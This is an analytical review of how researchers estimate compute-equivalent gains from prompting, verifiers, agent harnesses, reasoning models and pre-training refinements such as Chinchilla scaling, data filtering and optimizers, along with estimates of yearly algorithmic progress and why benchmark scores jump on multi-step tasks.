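Verification still saves computation overall if the model doesn't answer too many questions. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. At about 200 tokens per solution, the saving in training compute would cover the extra computation for about 650 million answers. Chain of thought saves roughly nothing on each use. Compared with running PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version without it, adding chain of thought takes about ten times as much computation, and running the 540-billion-parameter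 version it beat takes about nine times as much. Toolformer saves computation in both training and use, not counting what the tools themselves need.

### When extra compute barely helps

The Minerva figure shows the danger of dividing by a small slope. PaLM's score on MATH rose from 1.5% to 8.8% as its parameters, and with them its training compute, increased 67-fold, a gain of about 4 points per tenfold increase. The smallest Minerva with voting scored 25.4%, which is 23.9 points above the smallest PaLM. At that rate, plain PaLM would need about six tenfold increases, or a million times the compute, to match it. Davidson and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation and got a gain of 1.2 million. They consider some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high and report only "over 2,000" in their main results.

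Another model's score suggests that the straight line is wrong. OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1% on MATH without Minerva's extra training. Extending PaLM's line to that score implies almost 400 times the compute of the largest PaLM, or about $10^{27}$ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, a later and stronger model, used only about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Different training data may explain part of davinci-002's advantage, but PaLM's scores were probably also on the flat part of a curve that gets steeper with more compute.

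Estimates based on PaLM also overstate the gains from other enhancements. Its largest version had too little training data for its size, so it was weaker than a model trained with that much compute could have been. Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain of thought using newer models that probably didn't have this problem, and found gains of 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks, compared with over 9 before. Most of these benchmarks involved less mathematics than the originals, which also helps explain the difference.

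On an eighth benchmark, Aqua, chain of thought raised the largest model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would mean that the method was harmful. The calculation failed because without chain of thought the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the estimated value of extra compute was negative.

### One domain, one baseline

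A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of gains on other tasks. More pre-training usually makes a model better at many things, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. InstructGPT is an extreme case. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations of following instructions, then applying reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Raters preferred its answers so strongly that Davidson and colleagues credit the fine-tuning with a gain of over 30 and the reinforcement learning with over 130. Multiplying these gives 3,900, although a footnote in their paper gives the combined gain as 4 × 130 = 520.

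The reinforcement learning trained the model to please raters, so their ratings are a very favourable test. On three other benchmarks, including one for truthful answers, a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a gain of more than 130-fold. On many others, there was little or no improvement. A plain model with 3,900 times GPT-3's training compute would presumably have been better at nearly everything. The 3,900-fold figure shows that more training on text prediction is a very inefficient way to make a model follow instructions, but it doesn't represent a general improvement of that size.

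The estimated gain also depends on the baseline. The survey gives LATS a gain of over 10 because GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Lifland and colleagues found four papers reporting GPT-4 scores on the same benchmark, which were 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, higher than all but one of them. The tenfold difference in training compute between the two models is also an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published it. LATS's developers confirmed to Lifland and colleagues that it makes each use of the model about 168 times as expensive, rather than 80 times as the survey estimated. This puts LATS over the 100-fold limit for a post-training enhancement.

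The survey's enhancements are also a selected sample. Researchers choose tasks that suit their methods, and they tend to publish the methods that worked and to compare them with larger models when the comparison is flattering. When Davidson and colleagues had several model pairs for one benchmark, they generally kept the highest ratio. Keeping the highest would be reasonable if every ratio were an exact lower bound on the same number, but it selects lucky results if the scores are noisy and favourable model sizes if the gain varies with scale. They have doubts about individual estimates but think that the estimates together show what a typical enhancement is worth. That seems fair for gains of around 5 on the benchmarks where researchers chose to report them, but not for gains in the thousands.

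### Combining many enhancements

A stolen or openly released model can keep improving as others add enhancements. Lifland and colleagues estimated the total gain from all the enhancements available at a given time, in the context of risk-assessment work by SaferAI.

They first lowered many of the survey's figures to represent an "average task". InstructGPT went from 3,900 to 30, and chain of thought from over 9 to about 3. They then judged how much each enhancement would add to earlier ones of the same kind, and sorted the resulting totals from largest to smallest. The largest counts in full, and each later one counts for less:

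$$G = G_0 \times G_1^{0.6} \times G_2^{0.6^2} \times G_3^{0.6^3} \times G_4^{0.6^4}.$$

Their latest totals are 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these would give about 860 million, while the formula gives about 45,000. Changing the 0.6 in the formula to 0.3 would lower the combined gain to about 1,200, and changing it to 0.8 would raise it to 2.4 million. Lifland and colleagues consider both constants defensible.

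The combined gain grew about tenfold a year, or between 4-fold and 40-fold depending on the constant. The data category may contain a mistake, because its running total rises from 30 to 134 at an entry that supposedly adds nothing to earlier methods. Without that rise, the latest combined gain would be about 19,000.

The evidence on how enhancements combine is limited and conflicting. On HotpotQA, Lifland and colleagues credit LATS with 39 points, an earlier agent method called ReAct with 9, and the two together with 49. If points add like this, compute-equivalent gains multiply, with no loss from combining them. Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. But Davidson and colleagues treat 39 points on the same benchmark as LATS's advantage over ReAct, so the two methods' separate contributions are unclear.

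Gundlach and colleagues ran a controlled test, but of changes to pre-training. Multiplying the individual gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two-thirds of the expected gain. This gives some support for discounting combined gains, but it doesn't show how large the discount should be for prompts, verifiers and tools.

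Lifland and colleagues describe their work as incomplete and partly guesswork, and ask readers not to take the tenfold rate too seriously. The rate may be too high because people used more compute on enhancements over the period, and too low because the data omit many enhancements. They expect these errors to roughly cancel out, but have no measurements to confirm this. They also doubt that the trend can continue for a single model. For example, no practical set of additions would make GPT-2 as good at competitive programming as GPT-4. They recommend experiments that test combinations on the same model, and suggest that future forecasts focus on scores rather than compute-equivalent gains.

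### Reasoning models

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* extended the measure to models trained to reason at length. It fits a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, using an S shape to allow for minimum and maximum scores, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting matched a hypothetical GPT-4o with about 9 times the pre-training compute. Across several benchmarks and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10 times.

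Part of this gain comes from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, and found that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributed a factor of about 3.2. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and extended reasoning multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts, so some may not meet the 10% rule for a low-compute method.

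The improvement was broad. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken improved little. Benchmarks tend to favour questions with easily checked answers, though, and reasoning models are also easiest to train on such questions.

Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For example, o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Some models' training data may have included the test questions. The fitted curve also doesn't account for improvements in pre-training, which could make the reasoning gain look too small.

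Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, but they usually use tiny models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, more pre-training was the better use of compute because the model hadn't yet learned enough to benefit from much reinforcement learning. More pre-training could also be better when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, even when more reinforcement learning was better for a single attempt. The value of reinforcement learning in units of pre-training compute therefore depends on both the budget and the number of attempts.

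### Agents

The measure works less well for agents, which use a model in a harness to carry out tasks over many steps. A language model on its own can't browse the web or run code, however large it is, so no amount of pre-training compute would let it match the agent. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two harnesses instead, and several newer studies do so, often while also measuring the effect of a better model.

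*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, reports how changing the model or the harness affected scores on software repair tests. In one harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. With the model fixed at GPT-4o, scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses, and the highest came from Agentless, a deliberately simple harness. These results suggest that a harness can matter almost as much as a new model, but the two comparisons start from different models and scores, so their point gains are hard to compare, as are gains on different benchmarks.

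In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), changing the harness moved the success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and upgrading the model moved it by 4 to 10. With only 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, and the differences are within the statistical noise. The difference in token use is much clearer. Changing the harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of 40, while upgrading the model changed it by a factor of at most 1.3. A compute-equivalent gain based only on success rates would not reflect this difference.

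Results for one model may not carry over to a stronger one. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that elaborate harnesses generally help weaker models more on SWE-bench Verified. The pattern is less regular for DeepSeek's models. The OpenCode harness did little for R1, helped V3 and V3.1 more, and barely helped V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 with it and 33.7 with a minimal harness. The paper suggests that very weak models can't use a complex harness properly and very strong ones hardly need it. The trend may reverse on open-ended work across a whole code repository, where *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a ten-model comparison in which stronger models gained more from the harness.

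Some harness gains may not carry over to tasks outside the test that produced them. Developers can now have a program revise a harness repeatedly and keep the changes that raise its test score. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates the resulting gain into overfitting to the test tasks, extra computation during use, and a remainder. The remainder is only an upper limit on the improvement that would carry over to new tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares optimised harnesses with larger models from the same family, which is close to a compute-equivalent comparison. It finds that an optimised harness can raise an agent's average single-attempt score while making the agent less able to solve harder problems.

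## Refinements of pre-training and whether they hold at larger scale

Prompts, verifiers and harnesses improve an existing model, while refinements of pre-training reduce the compute needed to train a new one to a given loss. These refinements fail the 10% rule for an existing model, but a company already planning to train a new one can adopt a better recipe for little more than the cost of testing it. Researchers nearly always test refinements on small models, so a refinement's value depends on whether its benefit shrinks or grows in models thousands of times larger.

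### Balancing model size and training data

Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on many. A model that is too small can't capture much of what the text contains, and one that is too large is trained on too little text to set its parameters well. Based on their 2020 scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. DeepMind found in its 2022 work on Chinchilla that model size and token count should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

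The rule of thumb that followed is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting $D = 20N$ into the formula gives $C = 120N^2$, so GPT-3's $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would best have trained a model with

$$N = \sqrt{3.15\times10^{23}/120} \approx 51 \text{ billion}$$

parameters on about a trillion tokens, which is less than a third of GPT-3's actual size and more than three times its data. The refinement adds no new part to the recipe and only changes the ratio between two numbers.

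Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 Kaplan rule to the small size of the models tested, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to using the same warm-up length in every run. The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules roughly agree at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge above them. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the Chinchilla rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the compute levels of 2023, and by a factor of less than 10 across most of the range now in use. Their calculation assumes developers followed the Kaplan rule and then switched, although many never disclosed how they chose their model sizes.

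The Chinchilla balance between model size and training data minimises only the compute for training. A smaller model takes less compute each time it runs, so companies with many users train smaller models on far more data than the balance calls for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimate the excess at up to 100 times for leading models.

### Better data

In 2019 a typical open dataset was OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a trained classifier to keep the pages most likely to improve a model. Cleaner text saves compute because the model spends fewer training steps on text from which it learns nothing useful.

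Patel and Han compared the contribution of data with that of the rest of the recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 compared with the 2019 data, while the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

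These figures depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, computer code and parliamentary proceedings, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because familiarity with ordinary web prose helps in answering the questions. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

Data gains may also shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity, so every poor page displaces something better. A large model can absorb more, and strict filtering might leave so little text that the model must be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at larger scale, $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the newest dataset's developers claimed a tenfold gain.

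Much of the work on the models stopped large training runs from breaking down, for example when gradients suddenly grew out of control. An experiment on small models shows little benefit from such a change, because small runs seldom break down. So Patel and Han do not conclude that work on the models hardly mattered.

Some training text now comes from other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress. This reduction in compute of more than 30 times applies only if the teacher has already been trained.

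Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and describes the period from 2022 to 2024 as largely scaling up. He thinks other changes are starting to contribute more, including new forms of attention at DeepSeek and the new optimizer Muon. He considers even the success of reinforcement learning partly a data breakthrough, because it required pre-trained models that could already solve some of the problems.

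### Changes to the architecture

The largest change was the move from recurrent networks to the Transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the saving from this move at 10 to 50 times at large scale. It also estimates that multi-query attention, which makes a finished model cheaper to run, saves nothing in training.

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from earlier studies that this roughly halves the compute needed. Other changes since 2017, each a few lines of code, concern how the model represents a token's position, how it keeps its internal values in a steady range, and which simple function it applies between layers.

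### Better optimizers

At each training step, software calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new parameter values. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient multiplied by a learning rate, the same for every parameter. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, also keeps two running averages per parameter, $m$ for its recent gradients and $v$ for their squares. As Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, sets it out in simplified form, each parameter $\theta$ changes by

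$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ lets a parameter with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients. The two averages take about 8 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters.

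Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix of averaged gradients can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ describe directions and $\Sigma$ gives the strength of the update in each. Muon replaces this matrix with approximately $UV^\top$, so that every direction gets the same strength and a few strong ones can't dominate. With a good implementation, the extra computation is below 10% per step. Developers use Muon for most of the model's internal matrices and AdamW for the rest.

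Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, including Muon, whose supporters have claimed that they halve the training needed, and a ninth that is claimed to cut it to a third.

### Many small changes together

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows that small refinements can add up to a large speedup. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 processors as fast as they can. The record fell from 45 minutes at the start in 2024 to below 3 minutes by 2025. Dozens of published changes contributed to this fifteenfold improvement, including faster low-level code, a different way of encoding positions, and the Muon optimizer. If each change cut the remaining time by 7%, about 37 changes would produce the same improvement.

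The contest measures time on fixed hardware, so part of the gain came from using the processors better rather than from needing fewer operations. Entrants also tune everything to one small model, one dataset and one target. Even so, some of their work has been used to train much larger models. Moonshot AI used a version of Muon for Kimi K2, and Microsoft used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

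Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of individual refinements with ablations, changing one component at a time and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. A few changes accounted for most of the gain. On a small Transformer, the choice among common learning-rate schedules made a negligible difference, and the better normalisation and optimizer each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

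Together the changes saved less than the product of their separate gains, because refinements can fix the same weakness. Patel and Han's figures show a similar shortfall. Their separate gains, factors of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from recipes, multiply to about 44, but the combined improvement of 1.57 times a year compounds to only 15 over six years. On a logarithmic scale, both experiments kept roughly 70% of the expected gain. If that held generally, ten refinements that each save a factor of 1.3 would together save a factor of about 6, compared with 14 if their gains multiplied.

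### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of only about 76-fold in small models, even with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenization. The best-known estimate of progress between 2012 and 2023 is 22,000-fold. To look for the remaining factor of 290, they tested whether some gains depend on scale.

Researchers trained recurrent networks (LSTMs) with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, tuning the learning rate for each. Some Transformers had modern components and others had the older components they replaced. The losses of these two sets fell at nearly the same rate as compute grew, so the newer components saved about the same fraction of compute at every size. The modern Transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as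 the modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

A difference in slope makes the gain grow without limit, at least on paper. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ for the Transformer and $B\,C^{-\beta}$ for the LSTM, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. Setting the two equal gives the gain at Transformer compute $C$ as

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

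The gain is thus itself a power law in compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and divided up the total:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| From the Kaplan to the Chinchilla balance | 3.7 times | 16% |
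| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, and both help much less in small models. Epoch AI's post gives slightly different figures, apparently from an earlier version of the study: gains of 6.3 times at $10^{15}$ FLOP, 26 times at $3\times10^{16}$ and more than 20,000 times at $10^{23}$.

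The objection to all these totals is that they extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The experiments ran from $10^{13}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP, and those on LSTMs stopped below $10^{17}$, so the result for $10^{23}$ lies at least five orders of magnitude beyond any run. In the figures from Epoch AI's post, the gain between the two measured points grew as compute to the power 0.42. Continuing at that rate to $10^{23}$ gives a gain of about 14,000 times. If the power were a quarter lower, the gain would be about 2,900 times, and if it were a quarter higher, about 65,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% either way and found that the two large changes still made up most of the total, so the ranking of those two changes is more robust than the total.

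The comparison may also underrate the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost no time learning how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning at every size could narrow the gap. They similarly struggled to get SGD to work on a Transformer with large batches, but other researchers have since brought it close to Adam with the right settings.

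The study did no experiments on data either. Epoch AI's post calls this a serious omission, because capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Scaling up a few old ideas can't explain that improvement, but better data might.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains mixture-of-experts models of increasing size. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, where the gain is always 2 times. The company could show this 63% growth just by buying more processors, without inventing anything.

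People with little compute gained much less from the decade's algorithmic progress. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate total algorithmic savings of perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times they expect from cheaper hardware over ten years. This dependence on scale also makes good ideas harder to discover, because an idea that would save a factor of 300 in a large run may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in the small run researchers use to decide whether to pursue it.

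### How fast software improves each year

The figure of 22,000 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that two other estimates are similar. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about 4 a year, and a study of falling prices found about 3.

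Newer estimates are mostly higher. They include one from Ho, Denain and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 | open recipes and data at $10^{19}$ FLOP, 2019–2025 |
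| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1 times | none given | model design and balance with data, extrapolated, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 2.8 times | 1.5 to 64 | pre-training only, measured by loss, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6 times | 1 to 50 | leading models across 38 benchmarks |
| Epoch AI's newsletter post | about 10 times | 2 to 50 | the author's guess for all training |
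| MIRI | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200 around an expected 20 | catching up with a known capability, 2023–2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate deliberately leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of gains. MIRI's estimate includes post-training and also measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a given score falls once some model has reached it. Developers who are catching up can train on the leading model's output and already know that the score is achievable. Progress at the frontier is a separate quantity. It is the amount the best models would improve through better software if compute stayed fixed.

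The rest comes from weak data. The MIRI analysis took thirteen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each level, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a subjectively weighted average implies a factor of about 60. The factors for individual levels range from 2 to 30,000 because some of the lines are fitted to a handful of models released within a few months.

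Readers criticised this in the discussion of the full post. One suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. The author removed both, which lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic accepted the correction but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some computation from training to use. But the critic's prediction for one score level implied an almost 13-fold fall over the following year, so the critic and the author disagreed more about the method than about the rate.

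The 2025 estimate of 6 times depends on a single slope, $k$, in its model of capability, $k\log F + b$, where $F$ is training compute and $b$ represents the quality of the software. Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. With $b$ rising by 0.297 a year, the yearly saving in compute is $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ times. The second generation alone gives 4 times and the third gives 20. A smaller $k$ gives a larger estimate because, if extra compute seems to help less, better software has to explain more of the improvement.

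*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows a deeper reason why that slope is hard to estimate from published models. Companies with better methods may also choose to use more compute, or less, and outsiders can't directly observe how good their methods are.

Suppose that ten times the compute truly adds 10 points to a score, and that over one year compute grows fourfold and scores rise by 12 points. Compute accounts for 6 of those points and better software for the other 6, so the software gain is equivalent to another fourfold increase in compute. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, a researcher comparing companies within the year might conclude that ten times the compute adds 20 points. Compute would then appear to account for the whole rise, and the researcher would estimate no software progress. If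 smaller companies have the better methods instead, the researcher might conclude that ten times the compute adds only 5 points. Compute would then appear to account for 3 of the 12 points, and the estimated software gain would be equivalent to a 63-fold increase in compute.

The bias can therefore run in either direction. Epoch AI's post, whose author also worked on the 2024 estimate, calls the criticism potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. It still considers a rate of several times a year likely, because quite different methods support it. One check compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took the same amount of training compute. The newer model's much better MMLU score implies a compute saving of 2 to 5 times a year.

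Forecasters can't simply add one of these numbers to a trend in compute. If much of the measured progress came from running old ideas at larger scale, that progress already depends on compute continuing to grow, and counting both in full would count part of the gain twice.

### Gains that shrink against a tuned baseline

A refinement's apparent gain can also come entirely from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues found that many optimizer studies had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3's recipe, which don't suit a small model. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore have appeared twice as fast as AdamW with the old settings, even if it was no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

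One study compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW. To make the comparison fair, it tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change improved the result. It repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data, then used the pattern to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It calculated each optimizer's speed-up over AdamW as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach that optimizer's final loss, divided by the number that optimizer used.

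No optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW. The largest speedup was about 1.4 times, in the smallest models, and it fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the speedup had no visible effect on ordinary benchmarks, where models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% and those trained with Muon 67.0%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

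That prediction extrapolates well beyond the largest model tested, and it seems at odds with companies' later use of Muon for very large models. These companies may value something other than saving tokens, or they may have improved the method. The ranking also depends on the training setup. With 16 times the Chinchilla amount of data, an optimizer called Soap beat Muon. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other methods above Muon, and Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to that study's smaller batches (the amount of text processed before each update).

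Stopping a comparison early can also mislead, because the loss curves of two optimizers may cross several times as developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, adds that "faster" can refer to tokens, operations, hours or memory, and that a method may do better on one measure and worse on another. Xu concludes that no optimizer replaces AdamW in every setting. In the largest test of the AdEMAMix optimizer, for example, a model trained on 101 billion tokens matched an AdamW model trained on 197 billion, but Xu advises against expecting the same halving elsewhere.

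*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured how much of one reported gain came from tuning. The refinement, scaled weight decay, changes the Muon optimizer so that weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both versions, the original needed 1.52 times as much compute as the new one. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each version, the ratio dropped to 1.03. About 90% of the advantage had come from settings that happened to suit the new version better.

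The remaining 10% seems to be real, since the new version won in all four repeated pairs of runs. It also grew with size:

| Active parameters | Advantage with shared settings (bits per byte) | Advantage after tuning | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The share doubled partly because the untuned advantage shrank, but the tuned advantage also grew by about 43% while the model grew eightfold. Xin ran the two larger sizes only once per setting, and some of the best settings lay outside the range tested. Three tiny models are too few to predict the result for a model with billions of parameters.

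Fair tuning removed most of the gains claimed for optimizers. The remaining gains shrank with model size in Wen and colleagues' study but grew in Xin's, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with every increase in compute that Gundlach and colleagues tested. A small experiment can make a worthless change look good if its baseline is poor, and even with an excellent baseline it can miss a valuable change.

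### Refinements found by AI systems

As early as 2023, researchers used a program to search through possible update rules and found a new optimizer, Lion. It uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, so it saves memory by storing one average per parameter instead of Adam's two. In early reports, it beat Adam on many tasks. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, it sometimes beat AdamW and was never more than 5% slower, but it fell further behind as models grew, so it did not reliably save compute.

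Language models can now attempt this kind of work by writing and testing code. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make the program run faster. The average speed-up has risen from about 3x to about 52x over successive versions of Claude. This is good evidence that the models have become much better at a well-defined engineering task whose score they can check themselves.

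It is much weaker evidence about software progress. A program that runs 52 times faster may still need the same number of operations to reach the same loss, and the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the program was at the start. Large developers have already removed most of the obvious waste from their training code. The task also doesn't test whether a model can come up with a refinement whose benefit holds at a thousand times the scale.

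Improvements to data may suit automated researchers better. Patel and Han report a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements were of a kind that automated systems could find by training small models on differently filtered text and keeping whatever works. Such experiments need little compute, and their results are easy to compare. But the best filter for a small model may discard text that a large one could use, a problem that affects human researchers too.

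Compute therefore partly determines how much refinements found by AI could speed up progress. If most large gains appear only at scale, automated researchers would need very large training runs to recognise them, however many ideas they produced. Epoch AI's post describes this argument as suggestive but the evidence for it as shaky, because it rests mainly on the extrapolation from LSTMs. Automated researchers might also avoid the need for such large runs, for example by learning to predict from a series of small runs which changes will bring larger gains at scale.

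## Sudden jumps on one test and steady overall trends

A refinement that slightly lowers a model's loss can greatly raise its score on a particular benchmark. The size of the increase often depends more on the benchmark's design than on how much the model has improved. Measures that combine many benchmarks rise much more steadily, and forecasters can extrapolate them with some success. The argument's fourth premise, that ordinary forecasts leave out future gains from simple methods, must therefore be tested against overall trends as well as single scores.

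### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake at any step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. At 97%, it succeeds about 54% of the time. An improvement of 7 points per step has become one of 42 points on the task. With other numbers of steps, the same improvement looks very different:

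| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

On the 100-step task, the success rate would hardly change as per-step reliability rose from 90% to 97%, then jump as it rose from 97% to 99%.

Raising accuracy from 90% to 97% is a gain of only 7 points, but it means 70% fewer mistakes. A simple method can do this if most of the mistakes are of one kind, such as arithmetic errors that a calculator would remove. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, the longest task it can complete half the time has $\ln 2 / (-\ln p)$ steps, or roughly $0.69/(1-p)$. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage, which is about 7 steps at 90% and 23 at 97%.

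In practice, mistakes aren't independent. A model may notice an error and correct it, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. It may also misread the task at the start and get most of the later steps wrong.

The jump also depends on all-or-nothing scoring. With credit for each correct step, the score would rise from 90% to 97%, however long the task.

### Problems of similar difficulty

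Scores on a benchmark of single-step questions can also jump if the questions are about equally hard. A model slightly too weak to answer one of them is then too weak to answer nearly all of them, and a small improvement lets it answer most of them.

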